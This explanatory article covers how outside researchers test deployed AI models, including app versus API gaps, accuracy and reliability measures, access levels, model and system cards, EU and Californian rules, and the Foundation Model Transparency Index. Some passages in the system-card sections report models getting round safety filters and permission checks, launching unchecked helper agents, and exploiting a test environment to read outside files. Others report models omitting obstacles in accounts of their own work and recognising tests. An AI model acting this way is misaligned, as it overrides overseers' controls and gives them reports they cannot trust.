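# How independent researchers document and evaluate deployed AI models

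## What outside researchers test, and what they can see

Independent evaluators, including journalists, academics, charities, specialist testing firms and government institutes, test and study AI models they did not build. They usually study *deployed models*, which people outside the company can already use through a product such as a chatbot or through a programming interface. They want to know how often a model's answers are right, whether that changes from week to week, and how relying on the answers affects people.

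The company that builds a model can inspect it, test it before release and watch how people use it, and it decides how much of what it learns to publish. Brundage (2026) observes that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, corporate financial statements or food supply chains. An outside researcher has to decide what to test, and then find out how much the company will let outsiders see.

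### The model and the system around it

The model in a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and turn the text a user sends into a reply. An *AI system* is the model together with the rest of the product, such as hidden instructions, search, tools and filters. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, similarly treats a model as an essential component that becomes a system only with additions such as a user interface.

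Most people reach a commercial model through an app or a website. Programmers can also use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. Researchers like the API because a script can send the model thousands of questions and record the settings each time. But the answers may differ from the ones people get in the app.

A claimant who asks an app about housing benefit may not see the same reply that a researcher gets by sending the same words through the API. In the app, the company first adds a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with one, and updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes only the version used in some chats with web search turned off. The app may also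 search the web, so that the reply depends on which pages come up. Through the API, a model normally searches only if the programmer sets it up to. A company may send free and paying users to different models, or run an experiment on some accounts without telling the users. It also chooses how much randomness goes into the app's wording and how long the model reasons before it replies, while an API user can often set these directly. A filter may alter or block the reply before it reaches the screen.

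In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe nine such layers. They put identical questions to seven chatbot products and their closest API counterparts, and the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers could keep some layers constant, but they could not check whether the app and API ran the same *model version*, a fixed state of a model that a company may replace without changing the product's name. Some of the 3.4 points may therefore come from differences between the models rather than from what surrounds them.

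The gap between API and app results doesn't always run in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of harmful and helpful chatbot behaviour, ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. The difference was starker in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), where Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim with a steady score of 75 through the API, but returned 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs on the website under the same model name. No standard correction can therefore turn an API result into a result about the app, so readers of any test need to know which of the two the testers used.

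### Accuracy, reliability and societal effects

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that are correct by a stated standard on a stated set of questions. Suppose researchers write 100 questions to test a chatbot that answers queries about benefit claims, a welfare adviser marks the replies, and 90 pass. The chatbot's accuracy is 90% on those questions by that adviser's marking. This figure may be a poor guide to what claimants get if the test questions are mostly about filling in the form but real claimants mostly ask whether their savings rule them out. A stricter adviser, who fails any reply that leaves out a deadline, would give the same replies a lower score.

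*Reliability* is how consistently a model stays correct when someone repeats a question, rewords it or asks it at another time. For example, the chatbot might correctly tell a part-time student on Monday that she can claim, then answer no to the same question on Tuesday. The difference may be due only to chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random. The company may also have edited the system prompt overnight, or the search may have returned a different page. The chatbot's average accuracy may stay the same, because it may now correctly answer another question it had been getting wrong.

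Wang and colleagues measure one part of this with *test-retest agreement*, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a model gets a question right with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the agreement on that question is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For example, two benefits chatbots could each have an accuracy of 90%.

- Chatbot A is always right on 90 of the 100 questions and always wrong on the other 10. Its agreement is 100%.
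- Chatbot B has a nine-in-ten chance of being right on every question. Its agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.

An advice charity could publish a list of ten topics on which nobody should trust chatbot A, but it could not do the same for chatbot B. High agreement between runs doesn't show that a chatbot is accurate, since one that repeats the same mistake every time also gets full marks for agreement. Five runs in one afternoon are also weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave next month. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reports that the Grok website had settled at a score of 71 after an unannounced change, but by February 2026, on the model it then ran, it gave mostly zeros.

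*Societal effects* are what a model's use does to people, groups and institutions, as distinct from what its answers contain. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, evaluates such effects, including how far AI can manipulate people's beliefs. For the benefits chatbot, an obvious effect to look for is a change in who applies, which the adviser marking replies would not notice. If every reply is correct but ends with a warning about penalties for false claims, some people with valid claims may give up. If confident typists claim more than before and everyone else claims the same as before, a larger share of the money will go to people who needed the help less.

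To measure a chatbot's effects, researchers have to study people, for example by comparing claims in districts that have the chatbot with claims in districts that do not. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) separates functional audits, which check whether a system still performs as intended, from large-scale impact audits, which often take long observation and more than one discipline. Accuracy is a poor substitute for an impact audit because the damage also depends on who receives the errors and whether they believe them. Even a rare error can do a lot of damage if it reaches the people with most to lose.

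### Who does the testing

A *first-party evaluation* is done by the model's developer, and a *third-party evaluation* by someone outside the company. In a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that usually "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares this to a company auditing its own financial statements, though it grants that developers' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and commendably open. Developers' own teams have the deepest technical access, and their tests may well be the best available. But readers cannot tell a good result from a carefully selected one.

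An *independent evaluator* is a third party that chooses its questions, controls what it publishes and is not paid according to its findings, so not everyone who works outside the company is independent.

Money is the least clear-cut of these. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and few people dismiss every audit as worthless. It matters more whether the fee, or the next contract, depends on the result. As a practical version of this test, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider whether an expert who evaluates models on its behalf shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Support in kind raises the same worry. A company can withdraw free API credits, which gives the researchers who use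 them a reason to avoid awkward findings.

A developer who chooses the test questions can avoid a model's weak spots without changing any answers, and one who sees the questions in advance can train the model on them. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risk, keeps some of its test tasks private to protect the tests' integrity. Under its rules, developers cannot redact results to hide poor performance. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes tensions over publishing findings in other arrangements, along with limited information and very short deadlines. A short deadline can restrict testing as much as a veto over the questions, since a tester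 with only a few days cannot ask many.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as requiring freedom from influence, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep doing so. By that standard, a newspaper that tests a chatbot once, with its own money and questions, does not qualify if it cannot afford a second round. This seems too strict for a single finding, but about right for a claim about how a product behaves over a year.

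### What a tester can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the usual definitions of access:

- With *black-box access*, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs, as any user does.
- With *grey-box access*, the tester also sees some internal values, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- With *white-box access*, the tester sees everything inside the model, including the weights and the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and can train it further to see what changes.

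Some researchers divide the range of access more finely, into numbered levels. "Grey-box" also has a second meaning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for the access of a business that runs someone else's model. Such a business has the logs, the system prompt and the documents the chatbot consults, but cannot see inside the model.

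If the benefits chatbot gives claimants an old figure for the savings limit, a journalist with black-box access can prove the error and count how often it recurs. The benefits office that runs the chatbot can read the logs and may find that the search step keeps fetching an out-of-date leaflet. If the leaflet is current, the fault may lie in what the model learned in training, which only someone with developer-level access can investigate directly.

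*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true when testers query the product people use, but doubtful for much API testing, because apps and APIs differ. Casper and colleagues stress that black-box testers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that they miss rare failures because they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

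How much access researchers need depends on what they are testing. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from a US government agency, suggests that access to a system's inputs and outputs may be enough to look for unlawful discrimination, while judging the damage from malicious use of an advanced model may require much more. According to the report, companies hesitate to give wider access because it can expose trade secrets, weaken protections against misuse and reveal personal data.

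Even white-box access leaves out a good deal of evidence that lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues call access to this evidence "outside-the-box". *Training data* could reveal that a model was trained on the test questions, which would inflate its score. *Internal test results* would show outsiders where the developer has already found problems. *Usage data*, the records of who uses a deployed model, how much and for what, bear most directly on societal effects.

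The table shows what each kind of tester can usually access when a developer keeps its weights private. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone with suitable computers look inside the model.

| | Journalist | Academic | Contracted evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs (black-box) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some internal values (grey-box) | No | Rarely | Sometimes, by contract | Where a law grants it |
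| Everything inside the model (white-box) | No | No | Rarely | Where a law grants it |
| Training data | No | Rarely | Rarely | Where a law grants it |
| Internal test results | What the company publishes | What the company publishes | Some, by contract | Where a law grants it |
| Usage data | What the company publishes | Rarely | Rarely | Where a law grants it |

The column for contracted evaluators is the least settled. Vadlamani and colleagues place trusted third-party auditors at grey-box access. Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that the voluntary audits they knew of for leading private models gave auditors only black-box access and a little documentation, such as model cards (short documents that developers publish about a model). Access depends largely on the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends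 agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the evaluator finds something.

Sources also disagree about how much access regulators have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, while Vadlamani and colleagues give regulators grey-box or white-box access. A regulator's access depends on the law. The EU regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the Commission to demand source code, weights and any access that the provider's own employees have to a general-purpose model. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's use of the model.

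The entry on usage data may soon need changing for academics in Europe. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, with extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers will then be able to request company data for work on systemic risks, and other researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It is less clear how far these rights extend beyond the search function. If a claimant asks about savings limits in an ordinary chat that doesn't trigger a web search, researchers may have no right to request a record of it.

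## Model cards and system cards

Outside researchers usually start with what a developer has written about its own model. The best-known format for this is the *model card*, a short structured document on one model's purpose, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They pointed out that electronic components come with datasheets that describe how they perform under different conditions. Trained models came with very little documentation, and their faults often emerged only after release, when people complained. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

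### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card to have nine sections and fit on one or two pages. They filled in two example cards. The right-hand column of the table comes from their card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer writes down | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and what type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
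| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | What may change the results, such as groups of people, equipment and surroundings | Tested by age and gender; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | Which measures of error the developer chose, and why | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
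| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, or at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and what the developer did about them | The faces belong to public figures |
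| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type; only two gender labels |

In the section on factors, developers list everything they expect to affect performance, then what they tested, and explain any difference. Readers therefore learn about gaps in testing from the people best placed to know of them. For example, the smile detector's developers expected skin type to matter but had no public set of smile photos that recorded it.

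The choice of metric matters because a model can do well on one error rate and badly on another. Suppose the detector processes 200 photos of older men, 40 of whom are smiling. It labels 50 of the men as smiling, 36 of them correctly. It misses 4 of the 40 smiles, a *false negative rate* of 10%, but 14 of the 50 labels are wrong, a *false discovery rate* of 28%. In the real card, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, while men as a whole had a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the detector might suit an app that looks for fun moments in a photo album, where finding smiles matters more than being sure that someone isn't smiling.

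Their other example was Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. They compared version 1 of its model with version 5 on artificial comments, made by putting words for different groups into the same template sentences. Version 1 was bad at separating toxic from harmless comments when they contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian", as some users had already noticed. Version 5 performed much more evenly across groups. Anyone who relied on a card for version 1 would have misjudged the later model, so Mitchell and colleagues want developers to update the card with every release.

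"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for the least detail on training data, because a company may regard it as a trade secret. Perspective's training data was proprietary, and its card describes the sources only as comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

### Results broken down by group

Suppose the benefits chatbot correctly answers 97% of the questions from nine tenths of its users, who write in fluent English, and 77% of the questions from the other tenth, who don't. If everyone asks the same number of questions, its overall accuracy is

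0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 87.3% + 7.7% = 95%.

The chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly overall, but it gets 23% of less fluent users' questions wrong, compared with 3% of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 50 wrong, and 23 of those come from less fluent users, so a tenth of the users receive 46% of the errors. A benefits office that saw only the overall accuracy might be quite happy with the chatbot.

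Mitchell and colleagues call results for separate groups *disaggregated* and ask developers to publish them with confidence intervals. The intervals matter because a small group usually provides a small sample. If the office tests 1,000 questions in the same proportions, only 100 come from less fluent users. The 95% confidence interval for their 77% result is about 69% to 85%, compared with about 96% to 98% for everyone else. To get a precise figure for a small group, a developer has to test more questions from that group than its share of users would suggest.

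A detector can also seem accurate for each age group and each gender but do badly on a combination of the two. For example, it could be right for 98% of younger men and older women, but only 80% of older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 89% for men, women, younger people and older people. The card therefore needs *intersectional* results, which cover two or more characteristics at once. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men.

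Before anyone can compare a model's performance across groups, someone has to decide who belongs to which group. Where possible, Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people have chosen for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. Questions typed into a chatbot usually come with no such label. Developers can partly get around this by asking the same question in several languages or at several levels of fluency, though this tests ways of writing rather than groups of people.

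### From model cards to system cards

A *system card* is a document describing a model as released, including its safeguards, the tests run on it and its known risks. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish them for their leading models.

The nine sections work well for a model with one job. A general chatbot has too many uses for anyone to list in a few lines, let alone say which groups and conditions matter for each. Developers also have more dangers to test for. Unlike a smile detector, a chatbot might help someone break into a computer network, and newer models take actions on their own when they write and run code.

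Safeguards are another reason to document the whole system rather than the weights alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights and differ mainly in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

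The new format is much longer. Anthropic's card runs to more than 200 pages, which few people choosing a chatbot will read.

Companies do not use the two names consistently. Google and xAI used the name "model card" for their Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 documents, although both cover safety tests well beyond the original nine sections. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed those two documents and three from other leading developers, and found large differences in scope and emphasis. They also complained that many system cards are too general to act on, while others are incomplete or hard for outside auditors to understand.

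### Reading a system card from outside

Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September 2026. An outside researcher would first want to know which model the card describes, and Anthropic is fairly careful about this. It notes throughout whether it tested Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, and the results come from the final version of each unless it says otherwise. It is less clear about what Mythos 5.1 is, because the summary describes the product as having more permissive safeguards, while the introduction describes it as having none.

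Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, but ordinary users can reach only Fable 5.1, which affects how far the results apply to them. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so someone who sends the same requests through the API without that prompt may see worse behaviour.

On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. A net score usually subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 60 right and 20 wrong and declines 20, while another gets 64 right and 26 wrong and declines 10. The second is more accurate, but its net score is 38, compared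 with 40 for the first. A benefits adviser might well prefer the first model, because a claimant may act on a wrong answer but can ask someone else if the model gives none.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The card has sections on two multilingual tests, two health tests and a standard test for social bias. These are closer than a single overall score to the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, but good results in a language don't show how well the model works for people who write it badly.

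**Reliability.** The Mythos 5.1 card has no section on whether a user who repeats or rewords a question gets an equally correct answer. Anthropic does report that the model's answers were highly consistent across repeated interviews, but in those interviews the model was rating its own circumstances. Two other findings relate to reliability less directly: the model was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more willing than recent ones to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. This second finding matters to a business that runs a chatbot, because the business writes the system prompt.

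OpenAI is more explicit about how little its tests can establish. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a change log entry warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card lists only one test for hallucinations, which measures performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases are realistic, but users can flag only the errors they notice, so a claimant who believes a wrong answer about a savings limit won't report it.

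**Societal effects.** Anthropic groups its tests into seven areas, none of which is the model's effect on its users. The sections on self-harm, elections and political even-handedness assess how the model handles requests. They can show that a reply to a distressed user was appropriate, but not whether the user felt better or sought help. The test of political influence campaigns comes closer because it measures how well the model can manipulate its targets. But the targets were simulated, and the test appeared so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. Anthropic therefore classed the result as inconclusive.

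An outsider could repeat only some of the results in the card.

| Result | What an outsider would need | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public tests, such as those for health and social bias | The questions, the model and the settings | Mostly, while the model remains available |
| Standard tests of harmful requests | Anthropic's test questions and Mythos 5.1 | Only vetted users can reach Mythos 5.1 |
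| Influence campaign test | A "helpful-only" variant of the model, without safeguards | No |
| Misbehaviour in Anthropic's own use of the model | Anthropic's monitoring records | No |

To reproduce a developer's result, even on a public test, researchers need to know how the test was run. For example, a model that can search the web might find the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Anthropic prints its blocklist for the test in an appendix so that others can use the same one. Its comparisons with competitors are harder to reproduce because it took most of their figures from their own publications or public leaderboards, and the settings may differ.

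The last row of the table covers Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. The rate could be just under one in 10,000 or one in a million, and readers can't work out how many incidents there were without the total number of outputs.

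Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outsiders also contributed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produced findings consistent with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.1 poses a low risk in automated AI research. Another partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity but still published it.

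A card can also contain plain mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who tried to reproduce the best result in those two days would have used the wrong setting, but could later find the reason for the different result in the change log.

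Researchers have little time for this work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card was released. An academic team could easily spend longer than that designing a study, and by the time it published its results, many users would have moved to a model with a different card.

### What surveys of cards have found

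The leading laboratories account for only a small part of all model documentation. Many thousands of developers share their models for public download on the website Hugging Face. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the site. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied greatly in how informative they were. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

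Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, then tracked weekly downloads. Adding the cards was moderately correlated with higher download rates. This gives developers a selfish reason to write good cards, though the correlation could have other explanations, such as a general rise in interest in those models. The study also measured only downloads, so a useful card that persuaded someone not to use an unsuitable model would make the intervention look less effective.

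The study describes early practice, before the main legal duties applied. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards and found a similar pattern. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% bias and fairness, often superficially. Developers also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard for software to find the same facts in different cards.

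The *Atlas* goes further by scoring the documentation of 50 models automatically, in four steps:

1. For each item on a list, such as hallucinations or training data, the software searches the web for public documents about the model.
2. Three language models separately label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.
3. The majority label becomes the result for that item.
4. The software weights the items and adds them up to a score out of 100.

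Safety evaluation is worth 25 points, and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, are worth another 20. Hardware, software and energy use together are worth only 5. The exercise cost less than $3 in total, so anyone could afford to repeat it each month.

xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored around 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest losses came from deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety, for which the 50 models lost 148, 124 and 116 points in total. Each of these items is worth 4 points, so the most that 50 models could lose on one of them is 200. On average, then, the documentation missed 74% of the available points on deception, 62% on hallucinations and 58% on child safety.

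These figures depend heavily on how accurate the graders were, and Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. A majority vote helps if the three models make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible labels, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single grader. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the true gain is probably in between. The method uses three labels, so the graders may all disagree, and there is no rule for that case.

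The search step can also fail by missing a document, and the graders may then record as absent something the developer published. The paper is also inconsistent about its scale, with 23 items in the text and 36 in the table of weights.

Even perfect graders would measure only how much a developer had written. A detailed account of a badly designed hallucination test would score higher than a brief account of a good one. Mamirov and colleagues recognise that companies may write to raise their scores. They reply that their graders demand specific methods and results, and that comparisons with other companies over time would expose selective disclosure. These measures make padding harder, but they don't guard against specific claims that are wrong. The team used only public documents, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores whole companies, had drawn on information from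 developers.

### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could choose how much documentation to publish. The European Union and California now both require some, but they give outsiders very different rights to read it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on a model a narrower set of information, including what the model can and cannot do. Providers must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties towards authorities and product builders unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. Providers of models that pose such a risk must also evaluate the models, reduce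 the risks and report serious incidents.

Under these rules, a regulator can demand evaluation results, but a journalist has no right to them. The benefits office could ask for information if it built its own chatbot on the model, but a claimant could not.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires more public disclosure but covers fewer developers and a narrower range of risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest projects reach. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far third-party evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in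 a system card. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Summaries of the risks from models used internally go to the state's emergency services office, not the public.

As of December 2026, both sets of rules apply. The Californian law took effect in January 2026. The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In its September card, Anthropic lists the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, among the regimes its compliance framework covers. The Code has separate clauses on access for outside evaluators.

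The *Atlas* scores don't show whether a company meets these duties. Mamirov and colleagues took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the documentation required for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Annexes XI and XII list the documentation required for general-purpose models. Much of that documentation is confidential, so a search of public web pages can't find it.

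Neither law requires developers to publish accuracy for separate groups of users, which was at the heart of the 2019 proposal.

### Checking a card against the model

The main objection to cards is that their creators choose what to include. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' integrity. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits alongside cards.

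Defenders of cards can reply that a written claim about a named version gives outsiders something to check. This worked well for Perspective because the test sentences were open source and the model was available through an API. A sceptical student could have run version 5 on the same sentences and compared the results. Small discrepancies would not have proved much, but a developer who invented a large improvement would have risked getting caught.

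Checking is much less effective against omissions. If a developer runs 20 tests and publishes only the 12 on which its new model beat the old one, an outsider could repeat all 12, confirm every figure and still wrongly conclude that the model had improved at everything. A standard list of sections helps because readers can see when one is empty, which is how Liang and colleagues could show that so many developers had left out limitations. System cards have no agreed list, so readers of Anthropic's card will notice that no section covers repeated questions only if they think to look for one.

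Some developers publish findings that make them look bad. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. OpenAI reported that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that it had adjusted what they refuse after they became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting this plainly but interpreted some of the published results differently. OpenAI found that the new models performed much like the old one on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he took the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground.

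OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, outside researchers who repeat the tests in its card will get the same results, but those results will overstate how well the model behaves with users. A better check would use new questions that look like ordinary conversations, or records of real ones.

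Readers have to rely on the company's honesty and on the law for claims that outsiders can't test, such as Anthropic's figure of 0.01%. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That rule would not cover a developer that exaggerated how often its chatbot answers benefits questions correctly, although ordinary consumer protection law might.

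## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score what companies make public about their leading foundation models, but don't test the models themselves. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on which companies build many different products. Unlike system cards, which have no agreed list of contents, the index uses the same 100 items for every company, and the researchers publish the answers alongside the scores.

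The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM came top with 95, ten points above the previous record. The AI company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The team assessed models that were current in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are evidence of how companies behaved in 2025 and only a rough guide to what they publish now.

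### How the team scores a company

Each item on the list, called an *indicator*, is worth one point or nothing. In 2025, 34 indicators covered the inputs to a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its tests, risks and release, and 36 covered its use, including the company's policies, its monitoring and who the users are. For every indicator, the team wrote a definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. The work took about a year:

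1. The team revised the list and sent it to outside reviewers and an advisory board.
2. It asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their leading model. Seven agreed, and had four weeks to do so, or up to six with an extension.
3. It wrote the reports itself for six companies that it considered too important to leave out, using only what those companies had published.
4. Two team members scored each indicator separately, then discussed any disagreement until they reached a decision.
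5. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response. Many went on to argue their case in emails and meetings.
6. The team settled the scores and published all 13 reports.

Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part. One company told the team that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses.

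For the six companies that sent no report, the team also used an AI agent, built on Claude 4, to search the same official sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people checked everything it found. This is a little worrying for the 2023 edition, because researchers had no such help then and probably overlooked some published information.

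The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Draft scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two people who each awarded points at random 31% of the time would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%, of decisions. But the scorers initially disagreed on an average of 10 to 11 indicators per company, so Google's lead of 41 to 39 over Amazon is very weak evidence that Google is more transparent.

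The published reports show that some scoring decisions rested on fine distinctions. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI said that it trained o3 on public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". OpenAI got no point for describing how it acquires data, because the scorers thought the exact methods were unclear. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic did get the point for a fairly similar passage, which mentioned a web crawler, paid contractors and data generated inside the company. Anthropic lost the point on data processing because it introduced the two steps it named with the word "including", which left open whether there were others.

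### The scores since 2023

The averages for the three editions were 37, 58 and 41, but the team changed its method each time.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The original 100 | The team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

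In 2025, Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The next seven companies, in descending order, were Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, with scores from 46 to 26. Mistral scored 18. IBM's high score raises the average considerably, and OpenAI, in the middle of the ranking, scored only 35.

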